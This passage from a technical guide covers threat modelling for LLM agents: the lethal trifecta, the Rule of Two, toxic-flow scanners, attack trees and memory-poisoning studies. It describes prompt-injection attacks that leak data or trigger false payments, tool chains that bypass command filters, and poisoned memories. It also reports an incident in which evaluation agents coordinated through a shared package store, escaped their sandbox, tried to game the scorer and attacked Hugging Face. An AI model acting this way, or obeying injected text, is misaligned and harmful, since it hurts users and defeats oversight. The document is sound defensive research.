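The number of disclosure paths is the product of the numbers of entries, stores and channels, so it is zero if any of the three is zero. With Willison's trifecta test, a team checks only whether one of them is zero. This makes the test easy to remember, but it doesn't help a team that needs all three decide which path to close first.

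The trifecta also doesn't cover attacks that don't involve stealing data. Suppose the company removes the web fetcher, blocks images and links, and lets the assistant write only to colleagues. Private data can no longer leave the company, so the trifecta is no longer complete. But a stranger's email could still make the assistant tell the accounts department, in the user's name, to pay a false invoice.

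Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case by widening the third part. Within one session, an agent that acts without supervision should have at most two of these properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Sending an email to the accounts department changes something, so the restricted assistant still has all three properties and needs a human to supervise it. Meta suggests three ways for such an assistant to comply. It could read mail only from trusted senders (BC), work without sensitive data or systems (AC), or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft (AB). The first would rule out much of the office assistant's work, and the second nearly all of it. The third preserves the most work, but trusting every colleague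 as a recipient would let the false invoice through again, so a person should check messages to colleagues too.

Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. It might begin by browsing the web without access to private data, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. It must not switch back, because text from the web stays in the prompt.

In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the rule but objected to one of its combinations. Meta's diagram had labelled the combination of A and C "safe", and he pointed out that untrusted input plus the power to change things can cause harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any sensitive system, so an agent without B cannot affect anything that matters to its user's security. Meta also changed "safe" to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's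 reply answers the objection, but the team must still decide which systems are sensitive, and a team that takes B to mean only private data will get the wrong answer.

An agent can comply with the Rule of Two and still mislead its user. Suppose the office assistant can read mail and files but can only display plain text to the user. It cannot send messages, request web pages, load images or save notes, so it has A and B but not C, and it complies. A stranger's email can still get it to show false bank details, as in OWASP's example of the doctored invoice. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not protect against misinformation in an agent's response, which it classes among the "lower consequence outcomes" of prompt injection, but a company that relies on false bank details may lose a large sum. In the 20-cell table, this threat is the "Yes" where the mail row meets "Show an answer".

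## Searching automatically for dangerous combinations of tools

A team can count the office assistant's disclosure paths by hand, but a programmer's agent may have dozens of tools from several suppliers. Invariant Labs (2025), the firm behind the GitHub demonstration and by then part of the security company Snyk, proposed toxic flow analysis, in which software searches for toxic flows. A toxic flow is a way for an attacker to do harm by combining tools that are harmless on their own.

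### Toxic flow analysis

The analysis runs before anyone has attacked the agent:

1. The program lists the agent's tools and builds a graph of the sequences in which the agent could call them, including ones that no developer planned.
2. It labels each tool for trust, sensitivity and outward reach: whether strangers can write what the tool returns, whether the tool reads private data, and whether it can carry data out.
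3. It picks out the sequences that would break a security rule, scores them and reports them to the user.

Invariant Labs gave no formula for the scores. Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) adds that the graph can draw on records of what agents have done in production.

Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* defines two kinds of toxic flow. A data leak flow needs an untrusted content tool, a private data tool and a public sink tool, which match the three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. One tool may fill several roles, so a leak does not always take three tools. A destructive flow needs only an untrusted content tool and a tool that can do irreversible damage, such as deleting a file or sending money, so it covers some of the harm that the trifecta leaves out.

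### Four tools and 16 combinations

Suppose the company has blocked outside images and left out the assistant's memory. Four tools remain:

| Tool | Brings in strangers' text | Reads private data | Can send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Yes | Yes | No |
| Search files | No | Yes | No |
| Fetch page | Yes | No | Yes |
| Send mail | No | No | Yes |

The company could give the agent any subset of these tools, and there are 2⁴ = 16 subsets, counting the empty one. A subset allows disclosure if it has at least one "Yes" in every column. No single tool does, but three of the six pairs do:

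| Pair | Disclosure? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail, send mail | Yes | A stranger's email can make the agent send out other messages |
| Read mail, fetch page | Yes | A stranger's email can make the agent put other messages into a web address |
| Search files, fetch page | Yes | A hostile page can make the agent put a company file into a web address |
| Read mail, search files | No | Nothing can leave |
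| Search files, send mail | No | No stranger's text comes in |
| Fetch page, send mail | No | The agent has nothing private to send |

Every set of three tools contains one of the dangerous pairs, and so does the full set. That makes 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 dangerous subsets. (The same design also has eight disclosure paths, but only by coincidence. Read mail and fetch page provide two of those paths by themselves.)

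Adding a tool never removes a path, because the agent can still make every call it could make before. A program can therefore check whether any danger exists by testing the full set of tools. To identify which tools to separate, it must find the minimal dangerous sets, which become safe if any one tool is removed. In this example, those are the three pairs.

Invariant Labs wrote that a proper analysis must consider the "power set" of tools, meaning all possible combinations. For 20 tools, that is 1,048,576 sets. But a minimal set for disclosure needs at most one tool for each of the three roles, so the program only has to check sets of up to three tools. With 20 tools, there are 1,350 such non-empty sets.

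The office assistant stays unsafe whichever single tool the company removes. For example, it could still leak files through the fetch page tool if it lost read mail, or leak mail by sending it if it lost fetch page. The largest safe sets have two tools. The company could run one session that reads mail and searches files, and another that searches files and sends mail. The user would have to move information between them and avoid pasting a stranger's text into the session that can send mail.

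### What Snyk Agent Scan reports today

Invariant Labs released the method as part of a scanner called MCP-scan, which is now Snyk Agent Scan. According to Snyk, the program reads the configuration files of the agents on a computer, connects to their MCP servers to collect tool descriptions, and sends the tools' names and descriptions to Snyk for analysis. Scanning a local server runs the command in its configuration file, so Snyk advises scanning unfamiliar servers in a sandbox.

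In May 2026, Snyk still listed toxic flows among the scanner's findings. TypingMind's *Snyk Agent Scan*, a copy of Snyk's later documentation, describes the version that reports toxic flows as "planned for deprecation". Its successor reports scored risk indicators instead. Snyk's *Product Updates* announced the same change for the company's main command-line program in autumn 2026.

Snyk's *Agent Supply Chain Security* explains how the scores work in its product for companies. Each MCP server receives a score from 0 to 1,000 on several indexes, and by default a score of 600 or more raises an issue. Five indexes concern the tools:

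- manipulative wording in a tool description
- hidden instructions in a tool description
- untrusted content
- private data
- destructive capabilities

None of the five covers sending data out or combinations of tools. The office assistant's mail connector would presumably score highly for both untrusted content and private data, but the team would have to work out for itself that the web fetcher could be used to send that data out. As documented, the scanner that introduced the idea of toxic flows now produces something closer to component-by-component enumeration.

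This affects anyone following older advice. In April 2026, before the change, Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025), a regularly updated entry in the consultancy's technology guide, strongly encouraged teams to analyse toxic flows and recommended Agent Scan for doing so. A companion entry, *Agent Scan* (2026), more cautiously advised teams to check the scanner's false-positive rate in their own environment before letting it block a release.

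Snyk doesn't score some servers, for example because the scanner lacks the credentials to connect to them. It marks these servers "Discovery only", which a team should read as "unknown".

### Searching the source code

A tool's description may leave out what the tool does, so several research groups analyse the code instead. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCAN-MCP, which looks for dangerous chains of tools within a single MCP server. In the paper's example, one tool writes files and another runs commands but refuses dangerous ones, such as deletion. An attacker can use the first tool to write a forbidden command to a file and the second to run that file, because the second tool checks only the command it receives, not the file's contents.

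Neither tool's code calls the other's, so an analyser that follows calls between functions will find no connection. SCAN-MCP instead uses a language model to assess, for each ordered pair of tools, whether one could supply something the other uses or enable the other to run. It then applies fixed rules to keep only chains of up to four tools that begin with untrusted input, end in a sensitive action and pass data along at least once.

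The researchers ran SCAN-MCP on 10,121 servers offering 90,200 tools. It produced 27,123 reports, of which 31% described chains. They then tried to reproduce the reports from a sample of 100 servers and confirmed 124 out of 150 (83%), including 19 of the 20 chains. When they retried those 19 attacks using only the last tool in each chain, none worked. This is strong evidence that some flaws arise only when tools are combined, and testing those final tools one at a time would have missed these attacks.

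Zha and colleagues also removed parts of SCAN-MCP to see what each contributed on the same 100 servers:

| Version | Chains reported | Chains confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 20 | 19 |
| Without the filters that check the model's proposals | 96 | 27 |
| Without comparing tools with one another | 0 | 0 |
| Language model reading the code without SCAN-MCP | 8 | 6 |

The researchers could not measure recall directly because nobody knows how many chains the 100 servers contain. But the unfiltered version confirmed 27 chains, including all 19 found by the complete version, so the complete version found at most 70% of the real chains. Its filters avoided 68 false reports but excluded eight real chains. That tradeoff is good for a survey of thousands of servers but doubtful for a company examining a single agent.

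The analysts confirmed the chains by calling the tools themselves. This showed that the chains work, but not that a stranger's email could get an agent like the office assistant to use them. SCAN-MCP also examines one server at a time, so it would never compare the office assistant's mail and web tools if they came from different servers.

*AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analyses the agent program itself, so its graph can join tools from different suppliers. The graph also includes memory and approval steps. Of 5,399 programs, the analyser flagged 238 (4.4%) in which text from a prompt could influence what the agent passes to a sensitive tool. Those programs contained 4,357 such findings, and the most common side effect was sending something out. The researchers deliberately include every dependency that a program permits, so flagged paths are for a reviewer to investigate and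 may turn out to be harmless.

### Auditing the code around the model

An agent's harness can have ordinary bugs even when its tools are well chosen. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) audits the harness of OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers. OpenClaw can run commands, control the browser and use stored passwords.

The researchers began with STRIDE and applied it to data crossing three trust boundaries: from the user into the agent, from the agent to its tools, and from the agent to the network. At each boundary they asked what data an attacker controls, what privileged operation that data can reach, and which component should stand between them. These questions led them to five categories of flaw, in prompt handling, tool execution, isolation, network communication and authorisation. They left out denial of service and repudiation,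 which they judged unsuited to an audit of source code.

Some of these flaws depend on the order of events. An add-on may be harmless and the permission check correct, but the agent is still unsafe if it runs the add-on's setup code before the check.

Zhang and colleagues collected 446 published OpenClaw security advisories. They used the 229 oldest to write extra rules for two code scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, and tested the rules on the 217 that came later:

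| Scanner | Advisories detected with standard rules | With the extra rules |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

These figures are generous because a scanner got credit for flagging anything in a file that the eventual fix changed, even an unrelated line. The extra rules also raised many false alarms. On the current version of OpenClaw, the two scanners produced 3,473 and 3,756 findings. The researchers checked 25 from each and judged only three from each to be correct, a precision of 12%. All six correct findings came from narrow rules, and none came from the rules that fired most often.

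Tracing data through the whole program was also slow. On OpenClaw's 16,433 files, 21 of CodeQL's 104 standard security queries, including the one for command injection, did not finish within four hours each. The audit covers one product and only its disclosed flaws, so the same rules may do better or worse elsewhere. On this evidence, they would help a specialist decide where to look, but they raise far too many false alarms to block a release automatically.

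### Threat modelling in the build pipeline

In *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, Leath and Huang (2026) want a scanner to stop releases. They describe TITO, an open-source program that scans an agent's code whenever a developer proposes a change. It lists the system's assets and data flows, then sorts threats using an extended version of STRIDE and the layers of MAESTRO, Huang's own framework. Finally, it joins related threats into attack paths.

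The example is an assistant that can run commands, read and write files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. TITO found 24 assets, 169 flows and nine threats in about three seconds. Four of the threats involved data crossing a trust boundary unchecked, and each looked minor alone. The attack path connected them, running from the user's message through the model to the command line and the database.

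Leath and Huang report that every agent with tools has critical findings. If so, a team that blocked any code change with a critical finding could never release such an agent. TITO can avoid this by comparing the proposed code with the existing version and reporting only the threats that the change introduces or alters, so a developer who adds a tool can see what it makes possible without rereading the rest of the list. This seems to be TITO's most useful feature, since its full output can be long. It made 204 recommendations for one moderately complex agent.

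TITO covers only the first three of MAESTRO's seven layers, because the others depend on things that aren't in the code, such as how the company runs its servers. Leath and Huang are promoting their own work and give no error rates, so a team can't tell how many real threats TITO misses.

### Where the search goes wrong

These programs all need accurate information about what each tool can do. In *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, a 2026 study of MCP servers, an analyser detected tools' capabilities with a recall of 94% for Python and 96% for JavaScript and TypeScript. That is good for one tool, but errors accumulate along a path. If a leak needs three tools and the program labels each correctly 94% of the time, independently of the others, it will label all three correctly only 83% of the time. Suppliers may also lie about what their tools do. *MalTool* (2026) found that existing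 detectors miss many deliberately malicious tools and raise false alarms about many benign ones.

A label can also be right for one company and wrong for another. Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025) discusses an attack on Cursor, a coding agent, through Jira, a system for tracking tasks. Some companies automatically create a Jira ticket from each email to their support address, so anyone can write what looks like an internal document. The tool's code and description would not reveal this. For the office assistant, the label on company files is doubtful. If the files include documents from outsiders, the search files and send mail tools become a fourth dangerous pair, and the number of dangerous subsets rises from eight to nine.

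The scanner would have missed the Jira attack because it examined only the MCP servers that users had installed, and the attack relied on tools built into Cursor. Snyk added an option to include those tools. SCAN-MCP also left 10.7% of the tools it discovered out of its search because it could not match them to their code.

Some tools are too general for labels to help much. An unrestricted shell, which runs any command on the computer, can download a stranger's page, read private files and send them out, so it is a minimal dangerous set by itself. Adding one to the four tools gives 32 subsets, of which 24 are dangerous (the original eight and all 16 that contain the shell). A browser logged in to the user's accounts poses much the same problem. The analysis correctly identifies a danger but cannot show which tools to separate, so the team has to restrict the tool first, for example by cutting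 off the shell's network access or confining it to one folder. Filtering the shell's commands is a weaker protection, as the example of the forbidden command in a file shows.

The opposite problem is a path that exists in the graph but can never occur. If the company's mail server blocks all of the assistant's messages to outside addresses, a scanner that uses only the tool's description will still report the combination of reading and sending mail as a leak. Reviewers can dismiss such a path by pointing to the control that blocks it. They should not dismiss a path just because no user would ask for those calls in that order, since an attacker might.

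A scan also goes out of date when the agent gains a tool. Suppose the company lets the office assistant invite people outside the company to meetings. An invitation can carry private text, so the tools for reading mail and sending invitations form a new dangerous pair. TITO could catch this if a developer added the invitation tool in the company's own code. But the supplier of a remote MCP server can add a tool or change what an existing one does without anyone at the company proposing a change. Only a new scan of the server itself might then find the danger.

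## Attacks that pass through memory or several agents

A search for dangerous tool combinations usually covers what one agent can do in one session. But hostile text can stay in an agent's memory until a later session, or travel in a message to another agent with more powerful tools. In Christian Schneider's method for finding these longer attacks, the analyst follows an attack through the system as a story, then turns the story into an attack tree, a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into steps joined by AND and OR.

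### The five zones

Schneider divides a system into five zones and, in his Schneider conference slides, decides how far to trust each one:

| Zone | In the office assistant | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Input | Requests, mail, files, web pages and tool descriptions | Not at all |
| 2. Planning | The model's choice of what to do next | Not at all, where instructions come from the context |
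| 3. Tools | Mail connector, file search and web fetcher | Only for the current task |
| 4. Memory | The conversation so far and the saved notes | Uncertain |
| 5. Messages between agents | None | No more than the other agent's worst input |

Schneider uses the zones to decide where to look and OWASP's lists to identify the threats. At the end, he goes through MAESTRO's layers to check for parts that nobody considered.

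The analyst first assigns each component to a zone and lists the entry points. They then trace a realistic attack across the zones, asking at each step what could go wrong, which control would prevent it and what would happen if that control failed. They draw attack trees for the most serious attacks and choose controls for the steps. Finally, they assume an attacker knows about each control and adapts to it, and they check whether any type of session has all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

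Schneider does not say how many attacks to walk through. A team could choose starting points from a table of sources and sinks like the one for the office assistant, but such a table does not show the order of events, which matters a lot when an attack spans several sessions or agents.

### A customer-service system with four agents

The office assistant works alone, so it has nothing in zone 5. One of Schneider's examples is a customer-service system with four agents:

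- The triage agent reads customers' messages and routes their requests.
- The knowledge agent looks things up in documents and old tickets.
- The transaction agent changes accounts and moves money.
- The supervisor agent coordinates the others, handles approvals and keeps the audit log.

Suppose a customer sends a support request that contains instructions for the agents. The triage agent passes them to the knowledge agent, which adds genuine information and sends everything to the transaction agent. The transaction agent treats requests from other agents as already checked, so it changes an account. The supervisor logs an ordinary transaction because every agent followed the protocol.

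The agent most exposed to customers can therefore influence the one that changes accounts. A reviewer applying STRIDE to the transaction agent would ask whether somebody could impersonate the knowledge agent or alter its message in transit, but neither happened here. Signing the messages would not help, because the knowledge agent really did send them. This is another example of Hardy's confused deputy, with two more agents between the customer and the deputy.

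Trust labels reveal the attack's path quickly. The customer's message makes the triage agent's output untrusted, and the untrusted label then passes through the knowledge agent to the transaction agent. The labels don't show how likely the attack is to succeed or which control would do most to prevent it, but an attack tree can help with both.

The tree needs a specific goal at the top. Schneider warns that a goal such as "attacker compromises the agent" makes every branch below it equally vague. He has the analyst write an "evil user story", which names a person, what they want and why. Here, a customer wants the system to change somebody else's account so that the customer can take the money in it.

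### Calculating the tree

The tree below simplifies Schneider's. The percentages are invented for illustration, and each is the chance that a step succeeds in one attempt.

**Goal: the system changes another customer's account.** All four steps must succeed (AND):

1. The triage agent accepts the hostile instructions, from either of two places (OR):
   - the text of the request: 20%
   - an attached file: 10%
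2. The instructions reach the transaction agent by either of two routes (OR):
   - directly from the triage agent: 50%
   - through the knowledge agent: 40%
3. The transaction agent acts on the instructions: 50%
4. A human reviewer approves the change by mistake: 20%

If the steps are independent, the analyst multiplies at each AND:

P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B*).

At each OR, the attack fails only if every alternative fails, so

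P(*A* or *B*) = 1 − (1 − P(*A*)) × (1 − P(*B*)).

Step 1 therefore has a probability of 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28, and step 2 has a probability of 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70. The whole attack succeeds with probability

0.28 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.0196, or about 2%.

The analyst can now change the design and calculate again:

| Design | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.28 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.20 | 2.0% |
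| No human approval | 0.28 × 0.70 × 0.50 | 9.8% |
| Triage agent opens no attachments | 0.20 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.20 | 1.4% |
| No direct messages from triage to transaction | 0.28 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.20 | 1.1% |

Removing human approval makes the attack five times as likely, because every version of the attack otherwise has to get past the reviewer. Blocking direct messages cuts the risk by less than half, since the instructions can still travel through the knowledge agent. Schneider recommends separating exposed agents from powerful ones in this way, and the tree shows that the separation has to cover indirect routes too.

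A better control might be ordinary code that lets the transaction agent change only the signed-in customer's account. If the code works, the chance of reaching this goal falls to zero. The customer could still try to get a refund they aren't owed, but that goal needs its own tree.

Shostack's complaint that DREAD made guesses look like calculations applies here too, so the 2% should not be reported as a measurement. The comparisons are more useful. If the reviewer catches four in five bad changes, removing the reviewer multiplies the risk by five, whatever the other numbers are.

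### When the steps are not independent

Multiplying the percentages assumes that success at one step does not change the chances at the next. With agents, this is often wrong.

If all the agents run on the same model, wording that fools the triage agent may be very likely to fool the transaction agent too. If it always does, the probability for step 3 rises from 50% to 100%, and the attack's overall chance of success doubles to 3.9%. Suppose also that the reviewer sees only the transaction agent's summary. The summary may make the change look routine, and the reviewer's error rate might rise from 20% to 60%. The attack then succeeds 11.8% of the time, six times the original estimate, even though the company has removed no controls.

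A shared cause has the opposite effect at an OR, where it lowers the probability of success. If the request and the attachment contain the same wording, an agent that resists one will probably resist the other. The second attempt therefore adds little, and the probability that step 1 succeeds is closer to 20% than to 28%.

Controls can overlap in the same way. Schneider supposes that a classifier blocks about 85% of injections and a second safeguard blocks about 70%, though he gives no source for either figure. If the two fail independently, 4.5% of attacks get past both (0.15 × 0.30). If every attack that gets past the classifier also gets past the second safeguard, the figure is 15%.

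The remedy is to estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have succeeded:

P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*).

For step 3, the analyst would ask how often the transaction agent obeys instructions that have already fooled the triage agent. That is hard to guess, but a team can test it by running the agents together.

### Attacks that wait in memory

An attack through memory also has several steps. The agent has to read hostile text, save a note based on it, retrieve the note in a later session and act on it. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that misrepresents a user's preferences so that the agent forwards invoices to an attacker. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may apply the false preference to every later invoice.

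To measure the risk, they added hostile text once, to a tool result in an agent's first task. The agent then carried out more ordinary tasks in fresh sessions, with only its memory to connect them. It ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and each run stayed within one area of work, such as banking or travel. They tried five memory systems on 93 sequences of tasks:

| Memory system | Later tasks in which the agent retrieved hostile text | Share of those in which it acted on the text | All later tasks in which the attack worked | Runs in which it worked at least once |
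|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Graphiti | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Memora | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 38.7% |

The first two columns of figures form an AND, and the second is already conditional on the first, so multiplying them gives the probability that both steps succeed. For A-MEM, 0.898 × 0.234 = 0.210, which matches the next column. The retrieval figure includes runs in which the system never saved the hostile text, so multiplying by the chance of saving it would count that step twice.

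In Letta, the attack's successes across later tasks were not independent. The attack worked in 15.3% of later tasks. If the successes were independent, even the shortest runs, which had two later tasks, would have a 28% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.847²), and longer runs would have a higher chance. The measured rate was 16.7%, so an attack tended either to fail completely or to keep working in task after task. This may be because Letta keeps some notes in the prompt across sessions.

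An attacker who tailors the text to the memory system succeeds more often. After another model had refined the text, the attack worked in 46% of later tasks with Letta and 44% with A-MEM. It worked much less often in a harder test, which mixed tasks from all four areas of work and first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations. Memora then had the highest rate, 5.3%, and Letta's fell to zero. But the attack still worked at least once in 45% of Memora's runs, so a low rate per task can still mean a high risk over months of use.

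Whether a planted note changes an assistant's behaviour also depends on the user's later request. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports attacks that planted the intended note in 24 of 25 attempts on both ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In separate tests of the full attack, it changed an assistant's behaviour 41% to 74% of the time when the later request was closely related to the note, and at most 1% of the time when it was not. A team estimating the chance of retrieval should therefore consider which requests users often make.

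Deleting the original note may not end the attack, because an agent that acts on a hostile note may record what it did in a new one. In 8% of the A-MEM sessions where the agent retrieved hostile text, it retrieved only these later copies, and in another 32% it retrieved both the copies and the original. To clean up, a company needs to know which notes derive from which content.

### One user's content in another user's session

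When several people use the same agent, a note saved from one customer's session can enter another customer's prompt days later. Hostile text may then reach a user the attacker has never contacted. Private information can also spread this way, even without an attack.

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which searching a memory store shared by several users returned one user's entries to another. Any one of three measures prevented this: partitioning the store by user, filtering the search by owner, or checking the owner of each result before adding it to the prompt. The users were synthetic, but the measures are ordinary access controls that a company can test on its own system.

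In the customer-service system, these controls would need to cover more than the store called "memory". The knowledge agent also reads old tickets, so one customer's message could affect another customer through the ticket archive. A team can look for such routes by drawing the system once for each of two customers and checking for stores that appear in both drawings.

### Two studies of a healthcare assistant

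Nagaraja and Bahsi moved from STRIDE per element to attack trees on a fuller example, an assistant that answers patients' and clinicians' questions using health records and outside tools. They had already listed the threats to each of its components, but in *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) they found those threats too vague to rank, because each was tied to one component with no account of the harm it might cause.

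They therefore built trees for three goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records and cutting off access to them. For each attack they recorded what must already be true, what the attacker does and what harm follows. They then scored likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two. Four risks came from the first goal:

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
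| Wrong diagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted advice on medication | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorised procedures | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's information affecting another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

This is easier to act on than a list of threats to the "orchestrator", the researchers' name for the agent that coordinates everything. But the scores are their own judgements, and neither doctors nor other security specialists have checked them yet. The underlying threat model also treats flows inside a trust boundary as secure because the parts trust each other, but the customer-service attack depends on that kind of trust.

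In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) score the same assistant with CVSS, the standard scale for rating software flaws. For each step, they look for a similar published flaw in other software and use its exploitability score, which is higher for easier attacks. They take the highest score at an OR, because the attacker will choose the easiest option, and the lowest at an AND, because the hardest step determines the difficulty. They also adjust an attack's difficulty for how hard it was to gain initial access.

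In their example, an attacker can gain control of what reaches the model in five ways, which score 3.89, 2.84, 2.84, 2.22 and 2.07. The highest score is for breaking into a user's computer. Strong authentication reduces the score for hijacking a user's account from 2.84 to 1.23, but by their rules the score for the whole path stays at 3.89, because the attacker can still break into the computer. A list that scored each threat separately would show an improvement even though the easiest attack is still as easy as before.

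The rules can also hide a real improvement. Applied to the customer-service percentages, they give 20%, 50%, 50% and 20% for the four steps, so the result for the whole attack is the lowest value, 20%. Removing the human reviewer leaves that result unchanged, even though the attack becomes five times as likely when the probabilities are multiplied. Taking the highest and lowest values gives correct probabilities only if one underlying weakness decides every step. The 2% and 20% estimates for the customer-service attack therefore represent two extremes, complete independence and complete dependence between steps.

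The tree for prompt injection has a more serious problem. It requires the attacker to gain control of the user's input channel first, even when the hostile text arrives through an outside source such as a medical knowledge base. Someone who can edit that source doesn't need to hijack a user's account. A hospital following this tree could spend heavily on protecting accounts and see the score for indirect injection fall, while the attack remained as easy as before.

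Both sets of trees are built from threats on the earlier STRIDE list, so the studies show that trees can connect and rank the threats that enumeration finds. They do not test whether tracing paths finds threats that enumeration misses.

### Harm without an outside attacker

Agents can also do harm when nobody has attacked them, as Bishop Fox's agent does when it books a flight for the wrong year. Schneider therefore asks analysts to consider each agent both as something an outsider could hijack and as something that could go wrong by itself.

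An analyst tracing hostile content normally starts with what strangers can write, but to find harm that starts inside the system, the analyst has to treat everything an agent writes as a possible source. The memory survey describes experiments in which researchers used system prompts to give agents misaligned goals. The agents could save those goals for a later agent to pursue, even one running on a different model. When the researchers turned off the memory feature, some agents passed the goals on through shared files.

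### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in tests of how well its models could exploit software flaws. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared message board. About 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research.

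No human directed the attack. The test's designers had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents looked for ways to trick the automated scorer, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

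The message board was in an internal store of software packages. The agents needed the store to install software, but they could also use it to leave each other messages. As METR understands it, the store's design does not explicitly keep users' activity separate. A diagram of what OpenAI intended would have shown arrows between the store and each agent, but none between agents.

One agent started the main board, others found it, and their messages influenced what later agents did, so it would have been a mistake to treat the 1,200 agents as independent risks. METR found agents taking on experiments to get information for the group, even though those experiments could ruin their own chances at a task.

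A STRIDE-per-element review could have missed this flow. The reviewer would have asked whether somebody could tamper with the package store and whether it could disclose information. The answers would have been reassuring to a reviewer who thought only about outsiders or secret data, since a list of installed packages is hardly confidential. The danger arises because one agent can write to the store and another can read what it wrote.

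Whole-system analysis connects those facts, because the store is a sink for one agent and a source for the next. But an analyst who traced only strangers' text would have missed the board, since it began with OpenAI's own agents. The "models as threat actors" test would have been a better start, because it leads directly to asking what many attackers could do with a shared store. On balance, whole-system analysis had the better chance of finding the flow, provided the drawing showed agents writing to the store. If it showed packages travelling in only one direction, both methods would probably have failed.

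OpenAI's defences had a different focus. Its technical report lists their target risks as outbound network traffic, prohibited destinations and poor records of what a model did on the network. An OpenAI engineer gave a talk on 1 July about making each agent's sandbox very hard to escape, according to the technology news site The Stack. The agents exploited flaws unknown at the time to reach the internet through the package store, which OpenAI had deliberately let them use. Drawing the path in advance would have shown that the store was a way out of the sandbox and deserved close inspection, though it could not have revealed the flaws themselves. Jason Keirstead of the security company LangGuard AI told The Stack that agents could have taken packages from a read-only location, which would also have removed the place where they left messages.

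One OpenAI team had seen message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a security breach in early July did not realise how significant that activity was. They removed the shared login, blocked known routes and had the store rebuilt, which also erased the board. By 8 July, agents had found another way to leave messages in the store. The repairs closed particular weaknesses, but the original requirement was that no agent should be able to pass information to another by any route. OpenAI now warns that agents can combine weaknesses into attack paths that people may miss when they assess each weakness separately.

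*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that isolation between agents depends on the boundaries that tools and infrastructure enforce, and that giving agents separate task numbers does not isolate them. Its researchers examined 14 deployment cases and tested directly whether information could pass between agents. A team can do the same by having one agent leave a harmless marker everywhere it can write, then checking whether a second agent can find any of the markers.

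## Enforcing flow rules while the agent runs

Once a team has found a path that it wants to close, it can turn the path into a rule and have software check each tool call against it. For the GitHub leak, the rule could be that an agent which has read a public issue may not then open a private repository. Ntousakis (2026), in *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, describes a system called SAMOS that enforces this from a gateway, a program through which every call to an MCP server has to pass. A developer or administrator first labels each tool "high" or "low" for the confidentiality of what it reads and of where it writes. The attack then goes like this:

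1. The agent lists the issues in the public repository, and the gateway marks the session as low.
2. The attacker's issue enters the prompt. The model follows it and asks for a file from a private repository.
3. The gateway compares the file's high label with the session's low one and blocks the call.

The injection has worked in the sense that the model is trying to do what the attacker wants. But the private file never enters the prompt, so the agent can't leak its contents.

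The third step requires the gateway to identify the repository as private, and a tool's label isn't enough for this if the same tool reads both public and private repositories. Ntousakis suggests making the tool report each repository's confidentiality, or splitting the tool into a public and a private version. The office assistant would also need separate labels for trust and secrecy, because a single high-or-low scale cannot represent both.

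### Taking tools away

The bluntest rule is to remove an agent's dangerous tools as soon as untrusted text enters its prompt, which Brauchler calls "dynamic capability shifting". In his example, a shopping assistant checks the weather, and the forecast contains an injected instruction to buy a hundred copies of a book. If the assistant loses its purchasing tool before it reads the forecast, it can't carry out the instruction.

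After opening a message, the office assistant would be unable to send mail, request web addresses or save notes, and the chat window would stop loading images. This would close all 12 disclosure paths, but the assistant could no longer reply to an email it had just read.

Costa and colleagues measured how much a similar rule reduced task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. An agent running on GPT-4o completed 75% of the office tasks without protection, and 37% when a policy blocked consequential actions after the agent had read untrusted text. On the Slack tasks, the completion rate fell from 93% to 20%. A newer, better model than GPT-4o would probably gain little under this rule, because the rule blocks a call however well the model has planned it.

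### Splitting the work between two models

In many requests, the agent only needs to summarise untrusted text or pass it on. For these, Simon Willison proposed in 2023 using two models. A privileged model plans the work and calls the tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools and can only return a value.

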